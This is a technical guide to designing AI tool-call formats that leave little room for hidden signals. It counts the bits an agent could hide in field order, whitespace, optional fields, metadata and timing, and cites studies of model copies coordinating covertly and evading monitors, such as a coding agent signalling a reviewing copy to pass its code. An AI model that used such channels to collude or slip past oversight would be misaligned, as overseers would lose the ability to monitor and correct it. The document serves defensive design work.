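# Designing AI tool-call and action formats that leave little room for hidden signals

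## Hidden signals in tool calls: the problem and its terms

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that carries out actions for it, such as searching a database or saving a file. The model only produces text, so it acts by writing a tool call, which is a structured request to that software, usually in JSON (a plain-text notation for data). Most formats let the agent write the same request in several ways, or do the same job through different requests. A format's slack is the set of choices that neither the format nor the task settles for the agent.

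Slack matters because other AI instances may see the call. If one instance picks among equivalent calls by a rule that another knows or guesses, the pick carries a message that a human reader has no reason to notice. The format then contains a covert channel, a path that carries information although nobody meant it to. *Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) found frontier agents improvising covert channels in tests, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes unauthorized communication among agents that the company had meant to keep apart.

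### One call and its path

Suppose an agent has written a short report and has to store it. It might emit this call:

```json
{"name": "save_report",
 "arguments": {"filename": "may_sales.md",
               "body": "Sales rose 4 percent in May."}}
```

The `name` field identifies the tool, and `arguments` holds the data the tool needs. The Model Context Protocol, a specification for connecting models to outside software, uses a similar format. According to the protocol's *Tools* (2026), every tool has a unique name and a schema, and tools are "model-controlled", meaning the model decides when to use them. The client program passes the model's decision on as a `tools/call` request.

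A careful designer puts a gateway between the model and the tool. This is software that every tool call must pass through before it takes effect or others see it. The call then has four stages, and different instances can observe each one.

| Stage | What exists there | Other AI instances that can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The call as the agent wrote it | None, if the agent runs in isolation |
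| Gateway | The original call, and the version the gateway lets through | None, unless the gateway shows the call to an AI monitor |
| Tool | The call as let through, and its effect: here a file with a name, a text and a time of creation | A tool that is itself an AI agent; any agent that can list the folder or open the file |
| Log | A record of the call, its result and its time | AI monitors, agents that summarize or debug past runs, later instances that get the history as context |

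This list includes AI monitors because they are AI instances too, and may run on the same model as the agent they watch, as the monitor did in some of the games that Dineen and colleagues ran. Logs also reach further than their designers tend to assume. In *Secret Collusion among AI Agents*, the first formal treatment of hidden cooperation between frontier models, Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues (2024) suggest picturing a channel among agents as a shared message log that displays every message to every member. A log that many instances can read is such a channel, even if its owner built it for another purpose.

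Now take a second version of the call:

```json
{"name": "save_report",
 "arguments": {"body": "Sales rose 4 percent in May.",
               "filename": "may_sales.md"}}
```

Only the order of the two arguments has changed. The JSON standard, *RFC 8259* (Bray, 2017), defines an object as an "unordered collection" of name/value pairs, so a tool that follows the standard stores the same file either way. But an instance that reads the raw text can tell the two versions apart. A free choice between two distinguishable options carries one bit, the information in the answer to a single yes-or-no question, and a free choice among N such options carries log₂ N bits.

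A channel's capacity is the most information it can carry reliably, measured in bits per call or per second. This channel's capacity is one bit per call, so an agent that makes 300 calls in a session could send 300 bits, or about 37 characters of text, through argument order alone, and argument order is one choice among many. The capacity also depends on where someone observes the call. If the gateway puts the arguments into a fixed order before it passes the call to the tool and the log, an instance that sees only those two stages learns nothing from the order. If the gateway logs the original call first, the log still contains the bit.

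### Lampson's bill and Simmons's warden

Computer security researchers faced this problem long before language models. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs somebody else's program, the "service", and has to give it confidential data. He asked how the customer can be sure that the service will not pass the data to the program's owner.

Lampson listed ways a service might leak data to its owner. Some are crude, such as writing the data to a file in the owner's directory. Others need no file or message. For example, the service can vary how heavily it loads the machine while another program watches the machine slow down. The bill is an intermediate case. The service can hide data in the amount, and nobody can simply block the bill because the owner must get a copy. Lampson judged that a suitable restriction on the form of bills would cut this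 leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", and that eliminating it would take more far-reaching measures.

Lampson proposed that the customer, not the service, should determine everything that goes into the channel, a principle he called masking. For the bill, the service's owner publishes price rules, the customer computes the amount, and the service may only accept or refuse it, much as with an industrial purchase order. A supervisor, the part of the system that the customer trusts, enforces the arrangement. Where full enforcement would take too many resources, Lampson suggested bounding the capacity of any channels that remain.

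A tool call resembles Lampson's bill in that it has a legitimate purpose, somebody has to see it, and its form can be restricted. Lampson reserved "covert channel" for paths such as system load and classed the bill as a legitimate channel open to misuse. The wider sense of the term, which includes choices left open within a legitimate message, suits tool calls better. His method of enumerating every channel and then blocking or bounding it also applies to tool calls, as does his warning that there is probably no rigorous way to find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. Finding channels is easier in a call format than in an operating system because a schema has a finite number of fields, but the call's surroundings, such as its timing, belong to the larger and messier system.

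The cryptographer Gustavus Simmons presented the prisoners' problem in 1983. Two accomplices in separate cells need to plan an escape, but they can communicate only through messages that the warden's agents carry. The warden allows this on condition that he can read everything, and he hopes to fool one of them with a forged or altered message. The prisoners know this, so they insist on being able to check that a message is genuine.

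The solution is what Simmons called a subliminal channel. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) traces the idea to systems for verifying a nuclear test ban, in which the host country has to make sure that messages contain only what the parties agreed. In Simmons's simplest example, each message has two valid encrypted forms that decrypt to the same correct text. The host decrypts whichever one arrives and finds nothing hidden in the message, which he remarks is technically true. The receiver also notes which form arrived, and so gains one bit. The two `save_report` calls work the same way. They decode to the same content, and the choice between them carries one bit.

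The hidden part of a message can also be large. Simmons then discussed two digital signature schemes in which a signed message is about three times as long as its text. One third is the text, one third protects against forgery, and the remaining third, which serves neither purpose, could carry a hidden message as long as the open one. A cryptanalyst broke one of the schemes within a week of the talk, which made it useless for signatures but did not affect the principle. For a format designer, the lesson is that full access to the content does not prevent hidden messages, since Simmons's host could read everything.

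Motwani and colleagues distinguish passive wardens, which only read messages, from active wardens, which can also insert them. A gateway that rewrites calls is an active warden.

### The threat model

The adversary is a pair of AI instances, a sender that hides a signal and a receiver that reads it. They need no earlier contact or agreed code, because they may be copies of one model, and such copies tend to find the same options obvious.

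In *More than Independent*, Tan, Olhava and colleagues (2026) gave copies of a model a quiz with made-up answers, and gave each copy only some of those answers. The copies shared a wiki with no search function and no list of pages, so one copy could read another's notes only by guessing the exact page title. The prompt prohibited sharing. With two copies, a copy that lacked an answer got it from the wiki in 17% of cases, averaged over five models; with 128 copies, the figure was 56%. Groups that mixed two models did worse than the weighted average of the single-model groups, because the two models favored different page titles. The prohibition lowered the rate in 8 of the 14 models tested with and without it, but did not reliably stop the sharing.

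Shared habits have limits. Tan and colleagues cite work in which copies agreed less well when they had to settle on one exact hiding scheme. Dineen and colleagues found that agreement before any contact helped with some kinds of message and hardly at all with others. Relying on these limits would be unwise, though, because repeated interaction let several of the pairs that Dineen and colleagues studied compensate.

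The designer controls the format and trusts the gateway, which corresponds to Lampson's supervisor. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) makes a similar assumption. Its adversary decides what the agent tries to send and when, knows that the defense exists and can choose an encoding to evade it, but does not control the monitor's code or configuration. Trusting the gateway requires that every call pass through it and that it be simple enough to check. An agent that bypasses the gateway is outside this threat model, and stopping it requires isolation and access control rather than a better schema.

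A defender cannot eliminate hidden signals entirely because, as Metere points out, an agent can always convey one bit by sending something or sending nothing. *AgenticOS* (2026), a design for an operating system for agents, likewise treats timing, size and the choice among legitimate summaries as channels that cannot be eliminated, and aims to narrow them until they are slow and can be monitored.

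*A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) argues that even a small remaining channel is often not harmless. Unlike an ordinary program, which has no reason to prefer one fragment of a customer's record over another, a capable agent can work out which single fact would do the most damage and use the whole channel to send it. That fact might be whether the person is likely to default on a loan, and the receiver may already know from shared habits that the signal refers to it. On this argument, limiting leakage limits harm only if at least one of three conditions holds: the sender does not reason strategically, the two parties lack the common ground to single out a harmful fact, or the remaining capacity is smaller than the information in that fact. An agent that writes code needs only one bit to tell a copy of itself that reviews the code to "let this one pass",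 so the number of bits has to be read together with what a bit could trigger.

A model may send hidden signals because an attacker steers it or by its own choice, which requires no wish to deceive. Motwani and colleagues give a simple case in which an agent's objective is the sum of a goal and a penalty for getting caught breaking the rules. If cooperation helps with the goal and hiding it avoids the penalty, hidden cooperation scores higher than both honest work and open collusion, so training toward that objective favors it. Metere lists the usual ways an attacker steers an agent: a poisoned tool result, a malicious add-on, or a web page with instructions planted in it.

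Models that act alone depend on conventions they happen to share or can learn. An attacker can supply any code in advance, including one that no model would come up with, and so can use every distinguishable option the format offers. A designer who does not know which case applies should therefore count all of the slack, including choices that seem too obscure for a model to exploit. Removing an option from the format prevents both misaligned models and attackers from using it.

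### Why the usual controls miss it

Most deployments already have security controls on what agents send. Encryption in transit stops outsiders from reading or altering a message, but here the sender and receiver are both insiders who see the call before encryption or after decryption. Tailor (2026) observes in *Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents* that such protection does not constrain deliberate signals inside a valid message. Destination allowlists restrict where a call may go, but `save_report` goes to a permitted destination. Secret scanners search for recognizable strings such as passwords and keys, but the two versions of the call contain the same strings. Metere calls these tools necessary but says that none of them addresses an ordinary-looking payload sent to a permitted destination.

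Building a better detector for hidden signals is difficult because either order of arguments is normal. The detector has to find a pattern across many calls without knowing what the pattern is, and *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that the best detector for a known encoding does not generalize to an arbitrary one.

Removing the sender's choice of how to write a call avoids having to guess what that choice might mean. The designer picks a canonical form, the single permitted way to write all calls that mean the same thing, and the gateway enforces it. The gateway's normalizer rewrites each call into that form. A strict schema, which fixes a call's fields and types and forbids anything else, limits what can reach the normalizer. Grammar-constrained sampling works earlier, while the model generates the call, by restricting the model to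 tokens (the short pieces of text it produces one at a time) that keep the output valid under the schema. If the arguments always appear in the same order, with `filename` first, their order can't carry a hidden signal, whatever code the sender uses.

The approach covers only the choices that somebody has listed, which is why Tailor pairs fixed admission rules with a separate attempt to recover hidden information from the calls that got through. The approach also cannot by itself settle a semantic choice, which is a choice between calls that differ in meaning but would all satisfy the task. For example, "Sales rose 4 percent in May" and "May sales were up on April" might both be acceptable reports, and a spelling rule cannot reduce them to one. Sometimes a tie-break rule can help. This is a fixed public rule that picks one of several acceptable calls, so that the agent doesn't choose. The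 residual capacity is whatever still gets through after all the defenses have acted, and its size has to be measured.

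## Listing the free choices in a call and counting them in bits

Before deciding what to remove from a format, a designer has to know where it leaves free choices and how much room they give. *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993) offers a precedent from operating-system security. It advised vendors whose systems were meant to hold classified US government data to find the channels, estimate how many bits per second each can carry, decide how to handle them, and test the result, in that order. For a tool call, the first two steps amount to listing the agent's choices and counting the alternatives.

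### The running example

The two-argument `save_report` call shown earlier was a simplified version. The full definition has six fields:

| Field | Required | Permitted values | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| `file_name` | Yes | Eight characters, each a lower-case letter or a digit | None |
| `content_id` | Yes | The identifier of a text stored earlier | None |
| `format` | Yes | `md`, `txt` | None |
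| `priority` | No | `low`, `normal`, `high` | `normal` |
| `notify` | No | `true`, `false` | `false` |
| `language` | No | `en`, `de`, `fr`, `es` | `en` |

If the agent leaves out an optional field, the tool uses the default. A call that relies on all three defaults looks like this:

```json
{"name": "save_report",
 "arguments": {"file_name": "maysales",
               "content_id": "c104",
               "format": "md"}}
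```

The call now contains an identifier, `content_id`, instead of the text of the report. The agent stores the text in an earlier call, and the storage software returns the identifier. The July release announcement of the Model Context Protocol (2026) recommends explicit identifiers like this for carrying state between calls, because the model can see them and pass them from one tool to the next. The agent still chooses the report's wording freely, but that choice is part of the earlier call and must be counted separately there.

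### The procedure

1. List every choice that the agent makes in producing the call, including the choice to make it at all.
2. For each choice, ask which other AI instances can see how it came out.
3. Ask whether the task settles the choice. If it does, the choice adds nothing. If it only narrows the choice, keep the alternatives that remain.
4. Count the different calls that are still possible and that a given receiver can tell apart. If there are N of them, the format leaves log₂ N bits open to that receiver.

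An agent's free choices fall into three groups. Spelling covers the different ways to write a call without changing its meaning, values are the contents of the fields, and conduct is how the agent behaves across calls.

| Group | Choice | In `save_report` |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling | Order of the fields | Up to 720 orders |
| Spelling | A default left out or written out | Two ways for each optional field |
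| Spelling | Whitespace | Four places per field |
| Spelling | Escapes, which replace a character by its numeric code | Possible in every name and every string |
| Spelling | Number forms, such as `100`, `100.0` and `1e2` | None, because no field holds a number |
| Spelling | Repeated fields | Possible unless the schema or the parser rejects them |
| Values | Tool name, where two tools do the same job | None, if only one tool saves reports |
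| Values | Fields with a fixed list of values | `format`, `priority`, `notify`, `language` |
| Values | Free strings and identifiers | `file_name`, `content_id` |
| Conduct | Order, number, size and timing of calls | Outside the schema, with counts of their own |

Research on steganography, the hiding of messages in innocent-looking data, can help a reviewer find free choices missing from the list. *A Revised Taxonomy of Steganography Embedding Patterns* (2021) classifies hiding methods by what the sender varies: how often an element appears, where it appears, what value it has, or a feature of its appearance such as upper or lower case. It puts reserved and unused values in a separate class. *Combining Different Existing Methods for Describing Steganography Hiding Methods* (2025) reduces the methods to two broad types, one that changes a state or value and one that changes whether or how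 often something occurs. A reviewer can check each part of a call for these kinds of variation. Checking how often a field can appear, for example, reveals repeated fields, which are easy to overlook.

Repeated fields matter because JSON does not strictly forbid them. Bray only recommends that names within an object be unique, and reports that many programs keep only the last value when a name is repeated, while others reject the object or return all the pairs. A call with two `language` fields might therefore work normally, and the value the tool ignores could still appear in the log.

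Among the choices about conduct, the easiest to miss is whether to make the call at all, which *AgenticOS* lists as a "presence channel". A schema for `save_report` can't remove that choice, because it applies only once a call exists.

**Visibility.** The search for receivers can start with the four stages a call passes through, but observers on the network also count. *From Privacy to Workflow Integrity* (Dangol, 2026) distinguishes observers on a network link, at a relay or gateway, at a registry where agents look each other up, and at an endpoint or in its logs. Even if encryption hides the content completely, an observer on the link still sees the two endpoints and each message's time, length and direction.

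Whether a path is covert depends on the policy. Gligor compares a policy that forbids all communication between two programs with one that permits it in one direction. A path in that direction may be a covert channel under the first policy and an authorized channel under the second. A reviewer of tool calls therefore needs to know which agent instances the operator wants to keep apart. If two instances may freely send each other messages, counting the signals they could hide in field order wastes effort.

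**What the task settles.** If a user asks for the report in German, a receiver who knows the request learns nothing new from `"language": "de"`. Tailor's measure of leakage accounts for this by counting only the information that the record of calls gives about the agents' hidden state beyond what the permitted task information already gives. Often the task only narrows a choice. If a priority field has three values and the instructions rule out low, two remain and the field carries 1 bit instead of log₂ 3, or 1.58. One format usually serves many tasks, so the count should assume the task that leaves the most options open.

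In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) measured information by the logarithm of the number of possible messages, partly because the logarithms for independent choices add. A field with 3 values and another with 4 allow 12 combinations, and log₂ 12 equals log₂ 3 plus log₂ 4. Shannon also pointed out that an engineer has to design a system for every possible message, because nobody knows in advance which one will occur. A defender likewise has to count every call the format allows.

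### Counting the spellings of one call

Holding a call's meaning fixed leaves only the choices of spelling to count. Suppose the task settles the file name, the content and the format, and wants all three optional fields at their defaults. The agent can still include or omit each optional field, and can put the fields that are present in any order.

If k of the three optional fields are present, there are C(3, k) ways to choose them, where C(3, k) is the number of ways to pick k things out of three. The call then has 3 + k fields, which allow (3 + k)! orders. The total is the sum of C(3, k) × (3 + k)! over k from 0 to 3:

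| Optional fields written out | Ways to choose them | Orders of the fields | Forms | Forms with optional spaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 24,576 |
| 1 | 3 | 24 | 72 | 4,718,592 |
| 2 | 3 | 120 | 360 | 377,487,360 |
| 3 | 1 | 720 | 720 | 12,079,595,520 |
| Total | | | 1,158 | 12,461,826,048 |

The 1,158 forms amount to 10.18 bits. Field order and field presence have to be counted together, because an absent field has no position. All 720 orders are available only when all six fields are present, and a call with three fields has just 6. Counting the two choices separately gives 9.49 bits for the order of six fields and 3 bits for the three optional fields, a total of 12.49. That corresponds to 5,760 forms, almost five times the correct number.

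Shannon dealt with the same difficulty in the telegraph, whose symbols are the dot, the dash, the space between letters and the longer space between words. Two spaces may not follow each other, because two letter spaces in a row would look the same as a word space. He therefore counted whole permitted sequences and obtained a capacity of 0.539 bits per unit of time. Counting whole calls is likewise the safe method whenever one choice in a call changes the options for another. The number of bits is then the base-2 logarithm of the number of permitted combinations.

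The last column of the table adds whitespace. JSON allows it before and after structural characters such as colons, commas and brackets, so each field has four places for it: before the name, after the name, after the colon and after the value. If each place may hold one space or none, a call with n fields has 2^(4n) possible spacings. Multiplying each row by this number and adding the results gives 12,461,826,048 forms, or 33.54 bits. Over a session of 300 calls, that is about 10,000 bits, or about 1,250 characters of text, compared with 37 from the order of two arguments.

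Even this count depends on restricting whitespace, because the JSON grammar allows runs of any length made up of spaces, tabs and two kinds of line break. Unless something limits the length of the call, the number of forms is unlimited. The count also ignores escapes. Bray notes that any character may be escaped and that the letters in its hexadecimal code may be upper or lower case. An ordinary letter therefore has two spellings, or three if its code contains a letter. The field name `format` alone has 2 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 144 spellings, or 7.17 bits. The starting total of 33.54 bits applies to a format that already forbids escapes, repeated fields and any whitespace beyond single spaces.

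How much of this a receiver gets depends on where it sits:

| Receiver | What it can tell apart | Forms | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI monitor or log reader that gets the original text | Every form | 12,461,826,048 | 33.54 |
| Tool whose JSON parser passes on the field order | Field order, and which fields are present | 1,158 | 10.18 |
| Tool whose parser discards the order | Which optional fields are present | 8 | 3.00 |
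| Network observer who sees only the length of the encrypted call | Total length | 74 | 6.21 |
| Agent that sees only the saved file | Nothing, since all forms produce the same file | 1 | 0 |

The two rows for tools differ because, as Bray observes, JSON parsers vary in whether they show the order of fields to the program using them. The row for the network observer assumes encryption without padding, so this observer sees the call's length but not its content. Writing out `notify`, `language` or `priority` at its default lengthens the call by 15, 16 or 20 characters, each space lengthens it by one, and together these can produce 74 different lengths. The observer therefore learns more about the spelling than a tool that reads every value but gets neither order nor spacing.

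A common mistake is to count choices that no receiver sees. A designer worried only about agents that list the shared folder would do better to look at file names, which those agents see, than to standardize the spacing of calls, which they don't. The opposite mistake is to count only the choices that reach the tool and forget that the log keeps the original text, including its spacing.

### Counting the values

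Now suppose the task leaves the values open. A name of eight characters, each chosen from 36 symbols, can take 36⁸ forms, about 2.8 trillion, which is 41.36 bits. The four fields with fixed lists of values allow 2 × 3 × 2 × 4 = 48 combinations, or 5.58 bits, so the name can carry more than seven times as many bits as those four fields together. The `content_id` field adds no bits if only one stored text fits the task, and 2 bits if the agent has stored four acceptable drafts.

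The capacity of a free string grows in proportion to its length. Metere uses this to calculate that n characters of base64, a common way of writing binary data with 64 printable characters, carry at most 6n bits. A field with a generous length limit can easily have more capacity than the rest of the call combined.

The free choices in ordinary prose are harder to count, because nobody can list every acceptable sentence and because the number of bits a passage can hold depends on what the sender and receiver know. In *STEGOGUARD-LM* (2026), the same 67-token reply carried 67 bits when the encoding method had access to the source model, and 2 bits when a method without that access hid the message in a choice of synonyms. A bit count for free text therefore means little unless the assumed access is stated. If the receiver may be a copy of the sender, it is safer to assume the larger figure.

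The bits for spelling and values do not add exactly either, because an optional field can be left out only if its value is the default. Choosing `"priority": "high"`, for example, removes one of the spelling options. Without whitespace and with the file name fixed, counting every combination gives 41,244 calls, or 15.33 bits, while adding 10.18 and 5.58 gives 15.76. With single spaces and a free file name, the starting total for the arguments is 80.45 bits per call, compared with a simple sum of 80.48.

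A sum of this kind can only overestimate, which is harmless if the aim is an upper bound but misleading if a designer uses it to work out how much a particular rule would save. For example, requiring every optional field to be present removes the omission choice but leaves the 720 orders. The spelling count without whitespace then falls from 10.18 to 9.49 bits, a saving of 0.69 bits rather than the 3 bits estimated from the sum.

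### What the count bounds

The count is an upper bound on the information the listed choices can carry, and they may carry much less in practice. Shannon's example is a teletype with 32 symbols of equal duration. Each symbol can carry at most 5 bits, and the actual rate depends on the source that feeds the machine.

Entropy measures how unpredictable a choice is when the alternatives are not equally likely. If the sender picks form x with probability p(x), the entropy is

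H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

Entropy reaches its maximum, log₂ N, when all N forms are equally likely. Suppose an agent's ordinary calls set `notify` to `true` one time in ten. The field has two values, so it counts as 1 bit, but its entropy is 0.47 bits. A sender that wants its calls to look ordinary must keep close to that frequency, so it cannot send a full bit per call through the field.

*Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) treats covert signaling between agents as a trade-off between throughput and stealth. The more closely the agents' behavior has to resemble innocent behavior, the less they can send. The paper defines covert throughput as the mutual information between the message one agent intends and the message its partner decodes. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, so it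 is zero if the decoded message is unrelated to the original.

However, replacing the count with the entropy of normal traffic would be unwise. That lower figure is valid only if someone watches for unusual patterns and the sender cares about being watched. If nobody examines an agent's spacing, the agent can use every spacing equally often. Habits also change with each new model, while the number of permitted forms changes only with the format.

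Noise lowers the figure further. The receiver may miss some calls, other agents may write to the same log, and the sender may fail to follow its own rule consistently. Let X be the form that the agent sends and Y what the receiver observes. The capacity C is the largest mutual information I(X; Y) that any choice of sending probabilities can achieve, and the quantities are related as follows:

I(X; Y) ≤ H(X) ≤ log₂ N, and therefore C ≤ log₂ N.

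The capacity equals log₂ N only if the receiver can tell all N forms apart without error. If a receiver misreads a one-bit signal in one call out of ten, in either direction and at random, the capacity is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits per call. If it misreads half of them, it does no better than guessing, and the capacity is zero. An error rate between zero and half slows a message down but doesn't stop it, because the sender can repeat itself or use an error-correcting code. Metere likewise defines residual capacity as the mutual information between the bit the sender embeds and the bit the receiver recovers, which testers can estimate from experiments.

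The rate per second also depends on how often the agent acts. At one call every ten seconds, the 80.45 bits in the arguments allow at most about 8 bits per second. This limit covers only the listed choices.

### Fields outside the arguments

A reviewer who reads only the tool's schema will miss part of the call. Tailor divides what an agent emits into message text, metadata, tool-call data, timing and actions on the environment, and the schema describes only the tool-call data. In the Model Context Protocol, the request that goes to the server has a wrapper around the arguments. Here is one, without some of the metadata that the protocol requires:

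```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "save_report",
            "arguments": {"file_name": "maysales",
                          "content_id": "c104",
                          "format": "md"},
            "_meta": {"traceparent":
              "00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-00f067aa0ba902b7-01"}}}
```

The rules for these parts, which Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) sets out, leave a great deal open:

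| Part | What the protocol permits | Room, if the agent writes it |
|---|---|---|
| `id` | Any string or integer that no other unanswered request from the same sender is using | About 54 bits for an integer in the range that JSON software handles exactly; no fixed limit for a string |
| `traceparent` | A trace code, with 48 freely chosen hexadecimal digits in this example | Up to 192 bits |
| `clientInfo` | The client's name and version, which the protocol does not verify | No fixed limit |
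| `logLevel` | One of eight levels, or nothing | 3.17 bits |
| Other entries in `_meta` | Additional metadata under other names | No fixed limit |

The trace code alone can carry more than twice as many bits as all the arguments together. Monitoring tools use it to follow a request from one service to another, so it may also reach more logs than the arguments do. The `id` appears twice because the server has to repeat it in the response. The protocol's schema defines `_meta` as an open map from names to values of any kind, so a reviewer cannot count its bits until somebody restricts it.

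These fields count toward the model's total only if the model can choose their contents. According to the documentation for the Model Context Protocol's TypeScript software, the client attaches the standard metadata to outgoing requests automatically. If the client also generates the `id` and the trace code, these fields add 0 bits to the model's total. If the client instead copies metadata that the model supplies, that metadata counts. If the agent can run code that contacts the server directly, it writes the whole request, and everything in the table counts. The list of choices should therefore record whether the model, the client software or the gateway writes each field.

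The July 2026 revision of the protocol also repeats the tool's name in an HTTP header, which comes before the body of the request. According to the Model Context Protocol's announcement, gateways can now route and authorize requests without parsing the JSON. A gateway that reads only the headers is faster, but because it doesn't examine the arguments, it leaves all 80.45 bits in place.

The same revision abolished sessions, so each request now has to include the protocol version and the client's capabilities, which the two sides used to exchange once at the start. Such changes can open or close channels even if the tool stays the same. Gligor gives an example from operating systems, where two programs can signal to each other by claiming and releasing shared memory. Assigning the memory in advance removes this channel, but other changes to the specification can create new ones. A count is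 therefore valid only for one version of the schema, the client and the protocol, and an update to any of them requires a new count.

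## Writing the schema: fields, values and file names

The arguments of `save_report` give a model up to 80.45 bits of free choice per call, and the schema's author can remove most of it before the model generates anything. Schemas are usually written in JSON Schema, a standard for describing which JSON data is valid. Most restrictions make the tool less convenient or less flexible, so each is worth deciding separately.

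### Field by field

By default, JSON Schema accepts fields that the schema does not list. A model that can add its own fields can put any amount of text in them, so an object that allows them has no capacity limit. Setting `additionalProperties` to `false` forbids unlisted fields, and the figure of 80.45 bits already assumes that setting. The drawback is that when the tool gains a seventh field, every gateway that still has the old schema rejects calls that include it. Designers can handle this by publishing a new version of the schema with each change.

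An optional field gives the agent two ways to ask for the default: omit the field or write the default value. The most thorough remedy is to delete the field. If a deployment only ever produces English reports, the operator can set the language in the tool's configuration, which is a small-scale form of Lampson's masking. If the agent does need the field, the designer should make it required, so that the agent has to state the default to get it. Calls then get slightly longer, and if the default later changes, some agents may keep writing the old one. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* gives the same advice for a different reason: each optional field roughly doubles part of the grammar that the company's software builds from the schema.

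One popular way of making fields required still lets the agent write the same call in several ways. OpenAI does not allow optional fields in strict schemas, and suggests emulating them by letting a required field take the value `null`, JSON's marker for "no value". If the tool treats `null` as the default, `"notify": null` and `"notify": false` do the same thing. With `priority`, `notify` and `language` all nullable, a call for the three defaults can be written in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways, so the agent can signal 3 bits, the same as if it could leave the fields out. Reviewers can easily miss this because the schema looks strict and every call passes validation. A `null` is harmless if no other value means the same thing, as with an expiry date of `null` for a file that never expires.

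Fixed lists of values, called enums, are preferable to free strings because a free string can carry more hidden information, even if the tool interprets it sensibly. If `language` were a string and the tool accepted `en`, `EN`, `eng` and `English`, the agent could hide 2 bits in its choice of spelling. Enums can also contain synonyms. If the list of priorities includes both `high` and `urgent` and the tool handles them identically, the agent can hide 1 bit in every call that needs high priority. One argument for strings is that a list may lack the right value and force the agent to choose a wrong one. Adding an `other` value helps, as long as no free-text explanation comes with it. When several values with different meanings would all satisfy the task, the schema can't determine which one the agent should choose.

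Numeric fields need limits and a step size. Suppose `save_report` had a field for the number of days to keep the file. A whole number from 1 to 365 can carry 8.51 bits, while a choice of 30, 90 or 365 days can carry 1.58. Coarse steps don't suit a task that needs an exact value, but few retention periods need one. Whole numbers are also better than decimals, because the same decimal can be written with any number of trailing zeros.

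A list can carry a hidden signal in its length and order as well as its values. Three recipients can be listed in 3! = 6 orders, so if the order has no effect, it can carry up to 2.58 bits of hidden information. For a short, fixed set of options, one required true-or-false field per option records the same selection without an order.

Free text is usually the largest field in a call. A handle, which is the identifier of a stored text (for example, `content_id`), can replace it. An instance that sees only the call then learns which text the agent picked, which is at most log₂ N bits for N stored texts, but not how the agent worded it. This helps only if fewer instances can see the store and the earlier call that put the text there than can see the new call. Handles also limit what an agent can do. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) calls a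 task data-independent if one sequence of tool calls solves it whatever the data contains. An agent that sees only handles can solve only these tasks. It can save a finished report, but it can't work through a to-do list, because it would have to read the list.

The schema can list the currently valid handles as an enum, which stops the agent from inventing one. But the list changes as the agent stores new texts, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have to process a changed schema before using it, which delays the first request with it.

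Tools themselves can be redundant. If `save_report`, `store_report` and a general `write_file` all produce the same file, the choice of tool can carry 1.58 bits. Aliases can be removed without losing any function, but general tools handle jobs that nobody foresaw. They also add redundancy, since an agent with a command line has dozens of ways to write a file. As a compromise, the designer can offer the general tool only for tasks that no specific tool covers. OpenAI's *function calling* guide describes a setting, `allowed_tools`, that limits a request to some of the available tools without changing the full list.

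### From schema to token mask

A schema in a prompt is only a request. Grammar-constrained sampling makes it binding while the model generates. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) describes the process, which has four steps:

1. The provider's software converts the schema into a context-free grammar, a set of rules that determines which strings are valid.
2. It prepares the grammar for fast lookup, which explains the delay when a schema is new.
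3. Before each token, it works out which tokens could come next under the grammar, given the text so far, and sets the probability of all others to zero. This filter is the token mask.
4. The model's remaining probabilities are scaled up to add to one, the software draws a token from them, and the process returns to step 3.

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, write the masked probability of the next token xₜ, given the earlier tokens x₍<ₜ₎ and the grammar G, as

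p_GCD(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎, G) ∝ p(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎) · 1[xₜ valid under G],

where the last factor is 1 for a valid token and 0 for any other.

Suppose the model has written `{"content_id":"c104","format":"` and gives `md` a probability of 0.5, `txt` 0.2, and invalid continuations such as `pdf` 0.3 in total. Masking the invalid continuations raises `md` to 0.71 and `txt` to 0.29. The agent can still choose between two values, and that choice can carry up to 1 bit. Suppose it writes `md`. If the grammar fixes the order and the spacing, the next characters must be `","priority":"`. When only one token is valid, it gets a probability of 1, however low its original probability was. The model can't signal through such a token, because a choice with one option carries log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

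Even when the schema forces the exact text, a model may be able to choose how to split it into tokens, for example by producing the same characters as one long token or two short ones. A log that stores token IDs could reveal that choice, and so could a live stream that delivers the call in pieces, if the pieces follow the tokens. Other instances can't detect the choice if they are shown only the completed text.

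### Checking the finished call instead

The alternative is to let the model write freely and validate the result. This works with any model, and the designer can run the validator without relying on a provider. But it is a weaker defense against hidden signals, because validators normally examine parsed data and so accept any field order or spacing.

A rejected call may also have been seen already. When Anthropic's Java library cannot convert a response into the expected form, the error message includes the response, so Anthropic advises developers not to log the error directly if the response may be sensitive. A log of rejected calls can likewise contain text that no schema restricted. Even if the log hides the text, the rejections are still visible. An agent that can fail up to three times before it succeeds can encode 2 bits in the number of failures, which ranges from zero to three.

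Constrained sampling still needs validation, because the software that enforces a grammar can be wrong. dottxt's *JSON Schema Structured Generation Comparison* (2026) tested how XGrammar, an open-source grammar library, handles individual JSON Schema keywords. XGrammar failed at least one test case for 31 keywords, while dottxt's own product did so for one. dottxt is a competitor and wrote the tests, and the result applies only to XGrammar version 0.1.29, but checking a finished call takes little compute. It is safest to use both methods, with a gateway that answers any invalid call with one fixed error code and keeps the rejected text away from other instances.

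### What the strict modes guarantee

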